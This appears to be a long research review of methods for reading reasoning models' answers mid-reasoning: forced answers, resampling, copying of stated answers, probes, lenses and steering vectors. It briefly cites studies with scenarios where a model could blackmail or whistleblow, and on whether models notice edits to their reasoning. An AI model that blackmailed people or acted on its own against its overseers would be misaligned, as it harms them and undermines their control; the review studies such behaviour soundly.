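Setting α to 4 cut the share of R1-Distill-14B's replies with a second token from 16.3% to 3.8% and roughly halved the average reply length. Boosting attention to the token just before the inserted one had the opposite effect, so the improvement didn't come from altering attention in general. For QwQ-32B, a smaller boost reduced the share only from 33.9% to 28.0%. This model usually produced a second token even without reasoning first, so Koh and colleagues think much of its behaviour is a learned habit.

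R1-Distill-14B had gone on reasoning after the cut on 99 of the 500 MATH problems. When the researchers suppressed this by strengthening attention to the inserted token, its accuracy on those problems fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. On the other 401 it rose from 86.3% to 89.5%, so the change didn't harm the model on all problems alike. Overall accuracy stayed at about 87.5%. Koh and colleagues conclude that the continued reasoning had partly made up for what the early exit removed.

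Koh and colleagues studied efficiency, so applying their results to the measurement of a model's judgement is an inference. A forced-answer readout normally includes an answer cue and takes the probability immediately, so the model cannot resume its reasoning. They found that such cues work well at producing an answer. When they placed the opening of a boxed answer after the inserted token, only 1.6% of R1-Distill-14B's replies contained a second such token. Average accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 73.3% without the cue, although DEER had already selected points at which the model was confident.

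A cue that reliably produces an answer can hide the fact that the model hadn't finished reasoning. A high probability on "B" then shows which answer the model gives under the cue, but doesn't show that the model had settled on B. To check, a researcher can stop the reasoning at the same point without the cue and let the model write freely. If the model often resumes reasoning, the forced answer is provisional at best.

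### Answers the model gives only because someone asked

If a model already has an answer partway through its reasoning, it should give that answer whether the cue is "Final answer:" or some other reasonable wording. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested this by applying two cues to the same unfinished traces from two models. The cues produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Many answers forced early in the reasoning therefore depend on the cue's wording. Over the whole set, both cues gave the right answer about equally often.

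Repeating the question doesn't solve this. On one mathematics problem, a DeepSeek model gave the wrong answer, 37, at ten consecutive readings before reaching the correct answer, 46. Mo and colleagues examined 1,500 traces from this model. In 736 of them, the model gave the same forced answer several times in a row and later abandoned it. Of these traces, 84.2% still ended with the correct answer.

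Two annotators also classified 134 cases in which repeated readings had agreed on a wrong answer. They judged that the model had really settled on the wrong answer in 24.6% of the cases and had not yet converged on any answer in 56.7%. The other 18.7% were errors caused by the answer format. All the cases came from one model and a rule that needed only a few readings to agree, which makes premature answers more likely. Still, they show why ten identical readings shouldn't count as ten pieces of evidence. Each reading uses nearly the same text as the one before, so a mistake in the reasoning can affect them all.

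How the researcher ends the reasoning also affects accuracy. *VERS* (2026) identified the point at which four forced answers in a row agreed, typically after about 540 tokens of reasoning, and compared several ways of proceeding from there. Returning the agreed answer gave an accuracy of 39.5%. Closing the reasoning and letting the model write a reply gave 49.4%, and letting it reason to the end gave about 53%. Letting the model write its own reply therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy. Koh and colleagues' findings suggest that one reason may be that the model does some of the missing reasoning in its reply.

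This could also help explain why studies disagree about DynaSoR. Mo and colleagues used its released settings and took the agreed answer as final, which reduced accuracy by 56 to 70 percentage points. Koh and colleagues let the model write a reply after the cut, and accuracy fell by about 3 and 10 points for their two 14-billion-parameter models. The chance to keep working in that reply is likely part of the explanation, but the models and settings also differed.

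### Sampling the rest of the reasoning

A researcher can estimate the distribution of final answers by resampling the continuation. This means keeping the trace up to a chosen point, letting the model continue to the end, recording its answer, and repeating this many times from the same point. The model writes each continuation as usual, without an inserted end-of-thinking token.

Resampling has the drawback of requiring much more computation than forced answering. If a researcher examines 30 points in a trace of 3,000 tokens and samples 100 continuations at each, with an average of 1,500 tokens left to write, the model must generate 4.5 million tokens. Forced answering needs only one short reading at each of the 30 points. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used a more detailed version that also tries likely alternatives to each token,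 and estimated that it takes millions of tokens for a single trace. Boppana and colleagues thought thorough resampling might require too much computation for models as large as theirs.

Zhou and colleagues compared forced answers with resampled ones at 379 points where a small DeepSeek model's forced answer to a mathematics problem was correct. They sampled four continuations from each point. On average, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. At the 12 points where the original trace had ended in a wrong answer, only 47.9% of the new continuations kept the right one.

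For this model, a correct forced answer was usually also the final answer. But the researchers selected only points where the forced answer was correct, so the comparison can't show how often further reasoning would have corrected a wrong one. Mo and colleagues' results suggest that this would happen often. They studied an agreement rule that cut token use by 32%, and found 216 stops where the model would have changed the agreed answer if it had continued. In 155 of these, stopping prevented the model from correcting a mistake, and in 16 it kept a correct answer that the model would have changed to a wrong one. In the other 45, both answers were wrong.

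Zhou and colleagues also changed the forced answer while barely affecting the final one. At 90 points in the reasoning where the model had the right answer, they inserted a false statement that it had made an error and that the correct answer was a different number. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was correct only 32.2% of the time and gave the inserted number 64.4% of the time, perhaps in part because it copied the number from the text. But when it continued reasoning, it finished correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false statement. A researcher using only the forced answer would have concluded that the statement had changed the model's judgement.

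The model might have found it harder to recover from a mistake of its own. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Thought Branches* that inserting outside text affected a model's reasoning less than sampling sentences with the desired meaning from the model itself. They suggest that unfamiliar text triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites it.

Resampling can also be used to test what a model's activations encode. Zur and colleagues trained a probe to predict the resampled distribution of final answers from the activations of Llama-3.2 3B. They measured its error with KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. The error was 0.11 with Llama's own activations and 0.19 with the activations of a different model that had read the same text. Always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85. Much of the information about the outcome was therefore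 in the text itself, and Llama's activations seemed to add a little more. The result comes from only ten algebra questions, so it is only suggestive.

### Averages over unfinished traces

Researchers often average the accuracy of forced answers over many questions and plot it against the length of the reasoning. These curves sometimes fall, which can happen even if long reasoning doesn't spoil good answers. Traces on easy questions tend to finish early, so the average at 4,000 tokens covers harder questions than the average at 2,000.

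Zhou and colleagues compared the same traces at the start and end of each 512-token interval to separate changes within traces from the effect of finished traces leaving the sample. For their smallest DeepSeek model, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy within the same traces rose by 8.5 points, but the departure of finished traces lowered the average by 16.8 points. They found the same pattern in six models from three families. A fall in the average accuracy of forced answers is therefore evidence that further reasoning turns correct answers into wrong ones only if the researcher has followed the same traces throughout.

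### Where forced answering works well

On some tasks, reasoning changes the result little, so forcing an immediate answer can predict it with little compute. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gave a forecasting model an empty reasoning block to force an immediate answer. This answer matched the one the model gave most often when it reasoned freely on 67% of questions in the main test, and on 64% and 56% in two other sets. Free reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test, while forced answering used 50 to 70 times less compute.

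The paper calls forced answering a "near-exact proxy" for the model's committed answer and confidence. That is fair for the model's average accuracy, but it overstates the match on individual questions, where the forced and committed answers differed at least a third of the time. When the forced answer was wrong, the right answer was usually missing from the forced distribution. Lack of knowledge explains this better than lack of time to think.

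The probability of a forced answer can also carry information that the answer alone doesn't. Mo and colleagues tested 3,520 stopping rules based on whether repeated answers agreed. Among the rules that lost no more than one percentage point of accuracy, the best saved 0.2% of the tokens. DEER, which uses the model's confidence in a trial answer, saved 28.2% and lost 0.33 points. DEER also measures at different places in the reasoning, so the researchers tried its confidence measure at their own regular intervals. It then saved at most 13.9% within the same accuracy limit, so the confidence measure was useful even without DEER's choice of position.

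*Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) measures the entropy, or spread, of the next-token probabilities just after an inserted end-of-thinking token. This single reading correlated with the average accuracy of 128 sampled answers. A reading taken after a line break was less informative, so the inserted token seems to bring out information about the answer, even though it doesn't always stop the reasoning.

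However, confidence doesn't reliably show that a model has finished reasoning. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tried confidence thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 and found high failure rates on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, even at cautious settings. On GPQA, failures became less common only at settings that saved few tokens. A threshold that works on one kind of question may therefore stop the model too soon on another. A researcher can check for this with a moderate amount of compute by forcing answers along every trace and resampling continuations from a few randomly chosen points, including points where the forced answer is wrong.

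## When the readout copies an answer from the preceding text

When a researcher forces a model to answer straight after a stretch of reasoning, that reasoning often already contains a possible answer. A cue such as "The answer is" can then lead the model to repeat a number or phrase from just before the cue. The measured probability may be close to 1, but it reflects the preceding text rather than a conclusion the model drew from the reasoning. Copying differs from label bias, which favours the same letter whatever the content, because the answer it favours changes with the text.

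### The same steps with a different ending

Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 8 pens and sells 5 pens, and the question is how many are left. A small model that copies strongly might give these probabilities after an answer cue (the numbers are invented):

| Text before the answer cue | Probability of 19 | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 8 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19. So 19 pens are left. | 0.97 | 18 (0.01) |
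| 3 × 8 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19. So 17 pens are left. | 0.07 | 17 (0.91) |
| So 19 pens are left. 24 − 5 = 19. 3 × 8 = 24. | 0.62 | 24 (0.33) |
| 3 × 8 = 24. | 0.40 | 24 (0.50) |

The top three texts contain the same two correct calculations. Replacing the last number lowers the probability of 19 from 0.97 to 0.07, and moving that number to the front lowers the probability to 0.62. The bottom row shows that the model can sometimes do the subtraction itself, since it does better with half the working and no conclusion than with all the working and a wrong conclusion. Checking the answer mass wouldn't reveal any of this, because the model is about to write a number in every row.

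### Copying in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, ran this kind of test on small instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. Liu tested each model on questions it had already solved from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. The method, called prefix completion, puts a worked solution at the start of the model's reply, adds the four hash signs that mark an answer in GSM8K, and lets the model continue. Liu took the most likely token at each step and scored the written answer, so the results show which answer ranked first but not by what margin.

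| Solution before the answer marker | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| All numbers wrong | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| Correct steps, wrong final answer | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Wrong steps, correct final answer | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Everything correct | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |

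The samples differ slightly between rows. Gemma's results are harder to interpret because the supplied format suited the model badly and it failed on four in ten of these problems even when given a perfect solution.

Liu estimates how much of the accuracy comes from copying by taking the gain from restoring the correct answer among otherwise wrong numbers and dividing it by the accuracy with everything correct. For Qwen this is (100 − 7.9)/100, or 92%. The abstract gives a range of 89 to 92% for the three models, although Llama's figures give 88%. Restoring the correct steps as well added at most 2.4 percentage points.

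This calculation shows that the models need the answer to be in the text, but not that they take whatever comes last. To test that, Liu left the correct answer in place and added a sentence with a wrong one after it. Qwen and Llama gave the wrong number 87 to 95% of the time. The rate depended heavily on the wording around the number, so the models were copying something that looked like an answer, not just the nearest digits. When Liu added the number alone, Qwen copied it 45% of the time and Llama 26%. With "Note:" in front, the rates were 21% and 34%, and with a phrase like "actually it should be", they were 77% and 85%.

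### Why shuffled steps still work

Earlier researchers found that shuffling the steps of written reasoning preserves most of its benefit to models, which is odd if each step depends on the one before. Copying explains this for arithmetic, because shuffling leaves the sentence with the answer intact and the model can often find it in its new position. In Liu's tests, Qwen kept 68% of the benefit and Llama kept 83%.

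Liu then fixed the position of the answer step and shuffled the other steps. Qwen was right 61% of the time with the answer at the front, 69% with it three-quarters of the way through, and 99% with it at the end. At the same positions, Llama was right 67%, 77% and 96% of the time. Most of the accuracy lost to shuffling therefore came from moving the answer away from the end.

However, a model that stays accurate when its reasoning is shuffled isn't necessarily copying an answer from it. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, gave newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models fixed reasoning for multiple-choice questions. In one setup, accuracy was 49.9% without the reasoning, 84.2% with it, 83.5% with its sentences shuffled, and 69.6% with all its words in random order. Removing every sentence that declared an answer didn't measurably reduce accuracy on two tests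 and reduced it by about half a point on a third. When the researchers replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the model chose that wrong option only 6 to 8% of the time.

These models seem to have used evidence spread throughout the reasoning. On a multiple-choice question, relevant words may be enough to pick out one of the listed options even when shuffled, but shuffled numbers don't give the result of a sum. Liu's replacement tests, which apply to arithmetic in small models, are better evidence of copying than the shuffling results.

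### Correct reasoning with a wrong stated answer

Since Lanham and colleagues, researchers have inserted errors into a model's reasoning to find which steps affect its answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, argues that many such studies have instead located the sentence that states the answer. Errors in the last third of GSM8K solutions reduced Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points, but by only 4 points after Garcia removed the line "The answer is X".

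Garcia also used conflicting-answer prompts, in which every step is correct but the last line states a wrong answer:

| Model | Accuracy, correct last line | Accuracy, wrong last line | Gave the wrong stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 39% | 30% |
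| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96% | 94% | 1% |

The abstract reports near-zero accuracy at 7 billion parameters across five model families, but the results show this only for the three 7B models in the table, one of which is a Qwen model retrained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Other models also followed the wrong line, but less consistently.

The wrong line was also worded more forcefully in the rows for Qwen 2.5-7B and Mistral than in those for the 14B and 32B models. With the milder wording, Qwen 2.5 gave the wrong answer 59% of the time at 7B, 6% at 14B and 1% at 32B, so the effect still weakens sharply within this family as size increases. But size isn't the only factor, since Qwen3-14B followed the wrong line about half the time.

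Liu found a much lower rate for Qwen 2.5-7B, which copied an added wrong number only 9.5% of the time. Both researchers used GSM8K and the same instruction-tuned model, but they presented the solution and the wrong answer differently. An estimate of how often a model copies therefore applies only to the format used to measure it.

Garcia also moved the wrong answer into a header before the question. Qwen 2.5-7B then gave that answer only 2% of the time and answered 94% of the questions correctly. An inability to follow the steps doesn't explain the copying. When Qwen 2.5-3B saw the solution steps without the answer line, it solved 58% of a separate set of problems, compared with 6% from the question alone. When Garcia added a line forcefully stating a wrong answer to the same solutions, the model gave that answer 87% of the time.

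To find out whether models settle on an answer before reasoning, Garcia had two Qwen models write their own solutions and forced an answer after each step. Among the problems each model eventually solved, the forced answer was already correct after one step in 3.5% of cases for the 3B model and 4.1% for the 7B model. Garcia concludes that these models work towards the answer as they write. This is probably right for word problems that take several steps. But a forced answer can copy the latest intermediate result, so a low score after one step is weaker evidence about what the model has worked out internally.

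### Three checks before interpreting an edit

Garcia proposes three checks for studies that corrupt reasoning, and they suit answer-probability readouts just as well.

The question-only control compares the model's accuracy with and without the reasoning. If accuracy doesn't clearly differ, the model may be answering from the question alone, and its stability under edits is weak evidence about the reasoning. Qwen 2.5-3B passed this control on GSM8K, scoring 97% with the reasoning and 6% without it.

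The researcher should also record where the text states the answer and whether it is always in the same place. If the place is always the same, Garcia recommends repeating the experiment without that statement. The replacement text should be chosen carefully, because when Garcia substituted a sentence about verifying the computation, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of its answer in 94 of 100 cases.

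A final check is to corrupt the beginning, middle and end of the reasoning separately. On a set of synthetic problems whose solutions didn't restate the answer at the end, errors in the first third cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while errors in the last third cut it only to 70%. Testing on GSM8K alone would have suggested that the end of the reasoning matters most.

Another way to prevent copying is to change what the reasoning implies without stating any answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used GPT-5 to cut off each model's reasoning before any comment on the conclusion, then make small edits, such as adding a negation, so that the text implied the opposite answer. If the model's answer changes, it can't have copied the new one from a stated conclusion.

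### When the test changes the mechanism

All these experiments assume that a model treats edited reasoning much as it treats its own. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption in *Schrödinger's CoT*. They had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in steps (such as 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546) and changed a digit in one step. On average, the next number the model wrote was consistent with the change only 39.3% of the time.

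Even when the model only had to repeat the final sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original one. Kang and colleagues infer that in at least half the cases the model had already determined its answer independently of the written reasoning. This doesn't follow, because "541 + 5" was still in the text and the model could have added the numbers again.

Their stronger evidence comes from controlling the model's attention to earlier tokens. For one of the addition steps, the model followed the altered number 21.1% of the time when its attention was free to adjust. The rate rose to 73.3% when the researchers imposed attention patterns recorded from other, unedited sums. It was 14.7% with patterns recorded from edited sums, so imposing a pattern doesn't by itself make the model follow the alteration. The model appears to rely on this number normally but shift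 its attention elsewhere when the number is wrong.

If this holds more widely, conflicting-answer prompts can lead us to underestimate copying. A model might copy a stated answer whenever it fits the steps and recompute only when it doesn't. Qwen 2.5-32B's resistance to wrong answers would then show that it can handle a contradiction, but not that it ignores stated answers in ordinary reasoning. However, the Brown evidence comes only from simple addition in one model, and most of the other steps showed a weaker pattern.

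Edits can also fail because they don't fit the surrounding text. Macar and colleagues found this with sentences from outside the model. In their scenarios, where a model could blackmail or whistleblow, replacements sampled from the model sometimes eliminated the behaviour.

None of this requires the model to recognise that somebody has tampered with its reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, asked four large open reasoning models whether their reasoning had been modified. The models usually did only slightly better than chance when warned that it might have been, and no better without a warning. On two of the three tests, most could not reliably tell that the second half of their reasoning was missing. A model can still correct an arithmetic error without attributing it to an outsider. When Kang and colleagues let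 GPT-OSS-20B continue freely after an edit, it openly corrected the error in 73.3% of the 60 cases they labelled by hand.

### When a model should copy

A model that has finished reasoning and written "So 19 pens are left" should answer 19. Copying that conclusion bases the reply on the reasoning, while working it out again would add another chance of error. Copying becomes a problem for the readout when the copied statement isn't the model's own final conclusion, such as an intermediate result, a suggestion from the user, an answer the researcher inserted, or a guess the model would have gone on to reject.

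Liu found that when the three small models wrote their own solutions, their final answers matched the last number in their reasoning 96 to 97% of the time, and 91 to 96% of the time when the answer was wrong. Liu takes this as further evidence of the shortcut, arguing that wrong answers would otherwise be spread over other numbers in the reasoning. But a model that miscalculates, writes down the wrong result and then gives that result as its answer would produce the same match. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to change or remove the last number.

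Legitimate copying also affects what the probability means. Suppose a model is unsure how to read a problem, so that 60% of its reasoning traces conclude with 19 and 40% with 17. After either conclusion, it repeats the number with a probability of 0.97 and gives the other with 0.03. A researcher who reads one trace will find 97% confidence in whichever number that trace reached. Averaged over many traces, the probability of 19 is

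0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.594

The 97% measures how reliably the model repeats the answer it has already written. To find out how divided the model is between the two answers, the researcher has to sample the reasoning many times.

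## Whether probes, lenses and steering escape the problem

An answer probability comes from the end of the network, so it depends on what the model is about to write, even if that is a copied number. Researchers can also examine the activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to that probability. At each token the activations form a long vector, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model compares this vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary to get the token's logit:

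z_v = u_v · h

Here h is the final activation vector and u_v is the stored vector for token v.

Internal readouts tend to depend on answer tokens, even though they usually take h from an earlier layer, which would seem to avoid the problem. To train a probe that predicts a model's answer, researchers use answers the model wrote as labels. A lens converts activations into scores for vocabulary tokens. Researchers who test a steering vector usually measure how far it moves the log-odds between two answers.

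### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tests whether a model's activations reveal its answer before it writes any reasoning. The researchers gave five instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, or whether a statement about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the final colon.

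They built the probe from 500 training questions per task, by averaging the activations for questions the model went on to answer yes and subtracting the average for those it answered no:

w = mean(yes) − mean(no)

They then scored 500 new questions by how closely the activations pointed in the direction of w. The table gives the AUC for separating the questions each model answered yes from those it answered no. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

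| Task | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 | 0.688 | 0.878 |
| Sports | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.924 | 0.956 |
| Social | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Anachronisms | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

These figures are for the best layer in each case, which makes the results look slightly better than they are. The researchers guarded against label bias by randomising whether A or B meant yes and training the probe on the meaning instead of the letter.

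The researchers suggest that the results on logic were weak because models work out those answers during the reasoning, which helped most on that task. Comparing the models makes this explanation less convincing. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 percentage points on logic from reasoning and had the best logic probe, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst. The smaller model's answers may have been more erratic and so harder to predict.

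A high AUC doesn't show that the model has decided, either. One of the social questions is whether "keeping things clean" is appropriate, and a probe that detected only whether a phrase is pleasant would predict the answer to many such questions. The researchers partly agree, since they think their probes pick up general concepts from which the answer follows, such as impossibility, rather than a record of the answer.

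On the anachronism questions, where the probes were nearly perfect, the models still changed their answers in 52 to 78% of cases after the edits to their reasoning described earlier, so the answers weren't fixed in advance either. The probes had predicted what the models would answer after their own unedited reasoning, which is narrower than a settled judgement.

### What steering adds to a probe

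Activations can contain information that the model never uses. To test whether the answers depended on w, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations at every token the model wrote:

h → h + αw

A positive α pushes towards yes and a negative one towards no. In every model and task, steering along w changed more answers than adding random vectors of the same length at right angles to w.

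The comparison with random vectors is essential because a model that can no longer reason and is guessing will change about half its answers to yes-or-no questions. At high strengths, the random vectors changed close to half the answers. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso report in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, another version of the paper, that w changed the answer in over 50% of cases. Without the random vectors, a reader couldn't tell whether that figure reflected a specific effect of w or general damage to the model.

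The researchers kept steering through the tokens that state the answer, and they acknowledge that part of the effect may come from biasing that final choice directly. The vector can't have worked by favouring one letter, because the letters were in random order, but it could still have acted on the choice between the two options and bypassed the reasoning. Stopping the steering just before the final answer would test this, but they leave that to future work.

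In its reasoning, one steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to reach the conclusion it was steered towards, so the steering vector had changed more than the last word. Another correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called that statement implausible. The researchers take the invented premises as a sign that the models could still reason. However, much of the steered reasoning was incoherent. In a random sample of 200 replies, the model that graded them found 108 with both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

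A probe can also predict an answer from activations even when steering those activations in a particular way doesn't change the answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, the probe's AUC on anachronisms was above 0.9, yet steering along w had a negligible effect compared with the random vectors.

### When the probe does the work

A probe with enough capacity can memorise the labels, and then its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They were studying ELMo, an early language model, with probes that identify each word's part of speech. In their control task, every word gets a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They define

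selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was slightly more accurate on the real labels, but it could learn almost any labels. On a second task, finding the word each word depends on grammatically, the network did slightly better with random labels than with real ones.

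Later work found a weakness in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reached 74.48% on random parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't help with a random task. They plausibly can here, because the random label depends on the word and the activations identify the word.

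A useful control has to target the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's reasoning will work when researchers transplant them. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising their position in the text. One control in the paper shuffles the success labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they had learned more than position.

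A probe that predicts answers before the reasoning could be using a shortcut, most likely the content of the question. Zur and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, comes closest to controlling for this. In it, a probe predicted one model's answers from the activations of another model that had read the same text.

A highly selective probe may have found something that merely accompanies the property being probed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity means the activations encode the property.

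### Probes trained without answers

Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022 to do without answer labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes two versions of each question, one followed by "Yes" and the other by "No". A probe that gives the probability that a text is true should give the two versions probabilities that add up to 1. The method searches for a probe that minimises

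(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

averaged over the questions. The second term rules out the empty solution of giving 0.5 to everything. The idea was that a model's knowledge has this consistent structure, so a search for the structure should find the knowledge.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features also have this structure. Suppose a probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of every question that mentions an animal, and does the reverse for every other question. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the probe gets a perfect score regardless of which answer is right.

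The proof leaves open whether training would find such a probe rather than one that tracks the truth. In experiments, Farquhar and colleagues found settings where training did find one, and the methods they tested seemed to pick out whichever feature was most prominent in the activations. They expect later unsupervised methods to have similar trouble, for instance in distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. A probe found this way may still track knowledge, but its consistency can't show that it does. The researcher needs outside evidence, which again means choosing questions with known answers.

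### Reading middle layers through the vocabulary

The logit lens, a technique from 2020, needs no training. It compares the activations from a middle layer with the token vectors that the model normally uses after its last layer. This gives a probability for every token, as though the model had stopped computing at that layer.

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents things the same way as the last one. Suppose a toy model has two numbers per activation. Its last layer uses the first number for "Yes" and the second for "No", while an early layer does the reverse. An early activation of (0, 3) then represents "Yes", but the logit lens shows "No". Such mismatches are more likely in early layers, because more of the network lies between them and the output. On one passage, the lens showed nothing interpretable in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

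*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) corrects for this by training a translation for each layer, so that the layer's translated activations reproduce the model's final output probabilities as closely as possible. In the toy model, the translation would learn to swap the two numbers. The resulting predictions tend to converge smoothly on the final output from layer to layer.

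But that training target is the same distribution whose faults a researcher may be trying to avoid. If a model is about to open its reply with "The", a well-trained tuned lens should show "The" at the earliest layer it can, even if that layer also contains information about yes and no. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, similarly reports that when a model computed something without writing it down, the tuned lens tended to show the upcoming output instead of the intermediate step.

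### Testing a lens by swapping concepts

That paper introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in a middle layer affects the final activations. For each layer, the researchers compute

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_layer(t)

where t is a token position and t′ is the same position or a later one. They average over positions and over 1,000 prompts, then multiply a middle-layer activation by J before applying the token vectors. Leaving out J gives the logit lens. Because the average covers later positions and many contexts, the lens shows words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point, whether or not they come next.

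The researchers tested this mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked it to think of a sport and name it, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model named rugby. Swaps across 14 categories reliably moved the new item towards the top of the output probabilities. This is weak validation on its own, because the researchers built the lens from effects on output tokens and say some such relationship was to be expected.

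In a second experiment, the researchers told the model that somebody might have implanted a thought and asked what it detected. They added the lens vector for a concept such as "lightning" only to the user's message, not to the model's answer. The model named the concept in most trials, and the edit didn't make it write the word earlier in its reply, as a general push towards saying "lightning" would have.

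They also checked whether the lens had found a special part of the activations or one of many that would work equally well. They split each concept's vector into a part made of 16 lens vectors and a remainder, and scaled both to the same strength. The lens part typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. Swapping the lens part put the new item among the five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they held the relevant lens readings at their original values, swapping the remainder had no effect.

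This is much stronger validation than a plausible list of words. But it supports a claim about what the model can report, and a model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. In one test, the model supplied an adjective where a passage required one, but the word "adjective" didn't appear in the lens unless the model was asked for the part of speech. A word's absence from the lens is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

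The basic lens also has vectors only for single tokens in the model's vocabulary, so it has none for an answer of several tokens, such as "whirlpool bath". Readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise, and those from the last few layers reflect the model's prediction of the next token, so a researcher still has to choose which layers to read.

According to Anthropic's summary of the work, once "France" is active in this part of the model, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. A representation used in several different computations is closer to a judgement than one that only raises the probability of a single word. With these representations suppressed, Claude still conversed normally and recalled simple facts but lost what the company calls its "higher-order cognitive functions".

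### A steering vector that supplies the first word

Some steering vectors act on the output tokens almost directly. If a researcher adds αv after the last layer, each token's logit changes by α(u · v), and so

change in log-odds of yes = α (u_yes − u_no) · v

ignoring a final rescaling step that many models apply. The question doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The vector moves "Yes" against "No" by the same amount for a question about otters as for one about arithmetic, just as a label bias would. A vector added at an earlier layer can have an effect that depends on the question, but a change in log-odds doesn't reveal whether it does.

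Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found a vector that works largely through one word. They used reinforcement learning to train single vectors that improve a model's mathematics, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. Its main effect was to make replies begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

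In a Llama model, the last-layer vector helped less and mainly promoted "Step". In Qwen, the vector one layer earlier helped more than the last-layer one and worked differently, mostly through the final layer's feed-forward network. It promoted "To" as well as words about the process of solving, such as "calculations" where the model would otherwise have written "solution".

The gains were real, since the researchers marked full solutions. But calling the last-layer vector a direction for reasoning would overlook how much the two-letter prefix "To" can affect a solution. The vector would also disturb a readout at the first token, because raising the probability of "To" lowers the total probability of "Yes" and "No", even if the ratio between them stays the same. An easy test for this kind of effect is to supply the opening word without the vector, as Sinii and colleagues did.

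### Vectors from the wrong task

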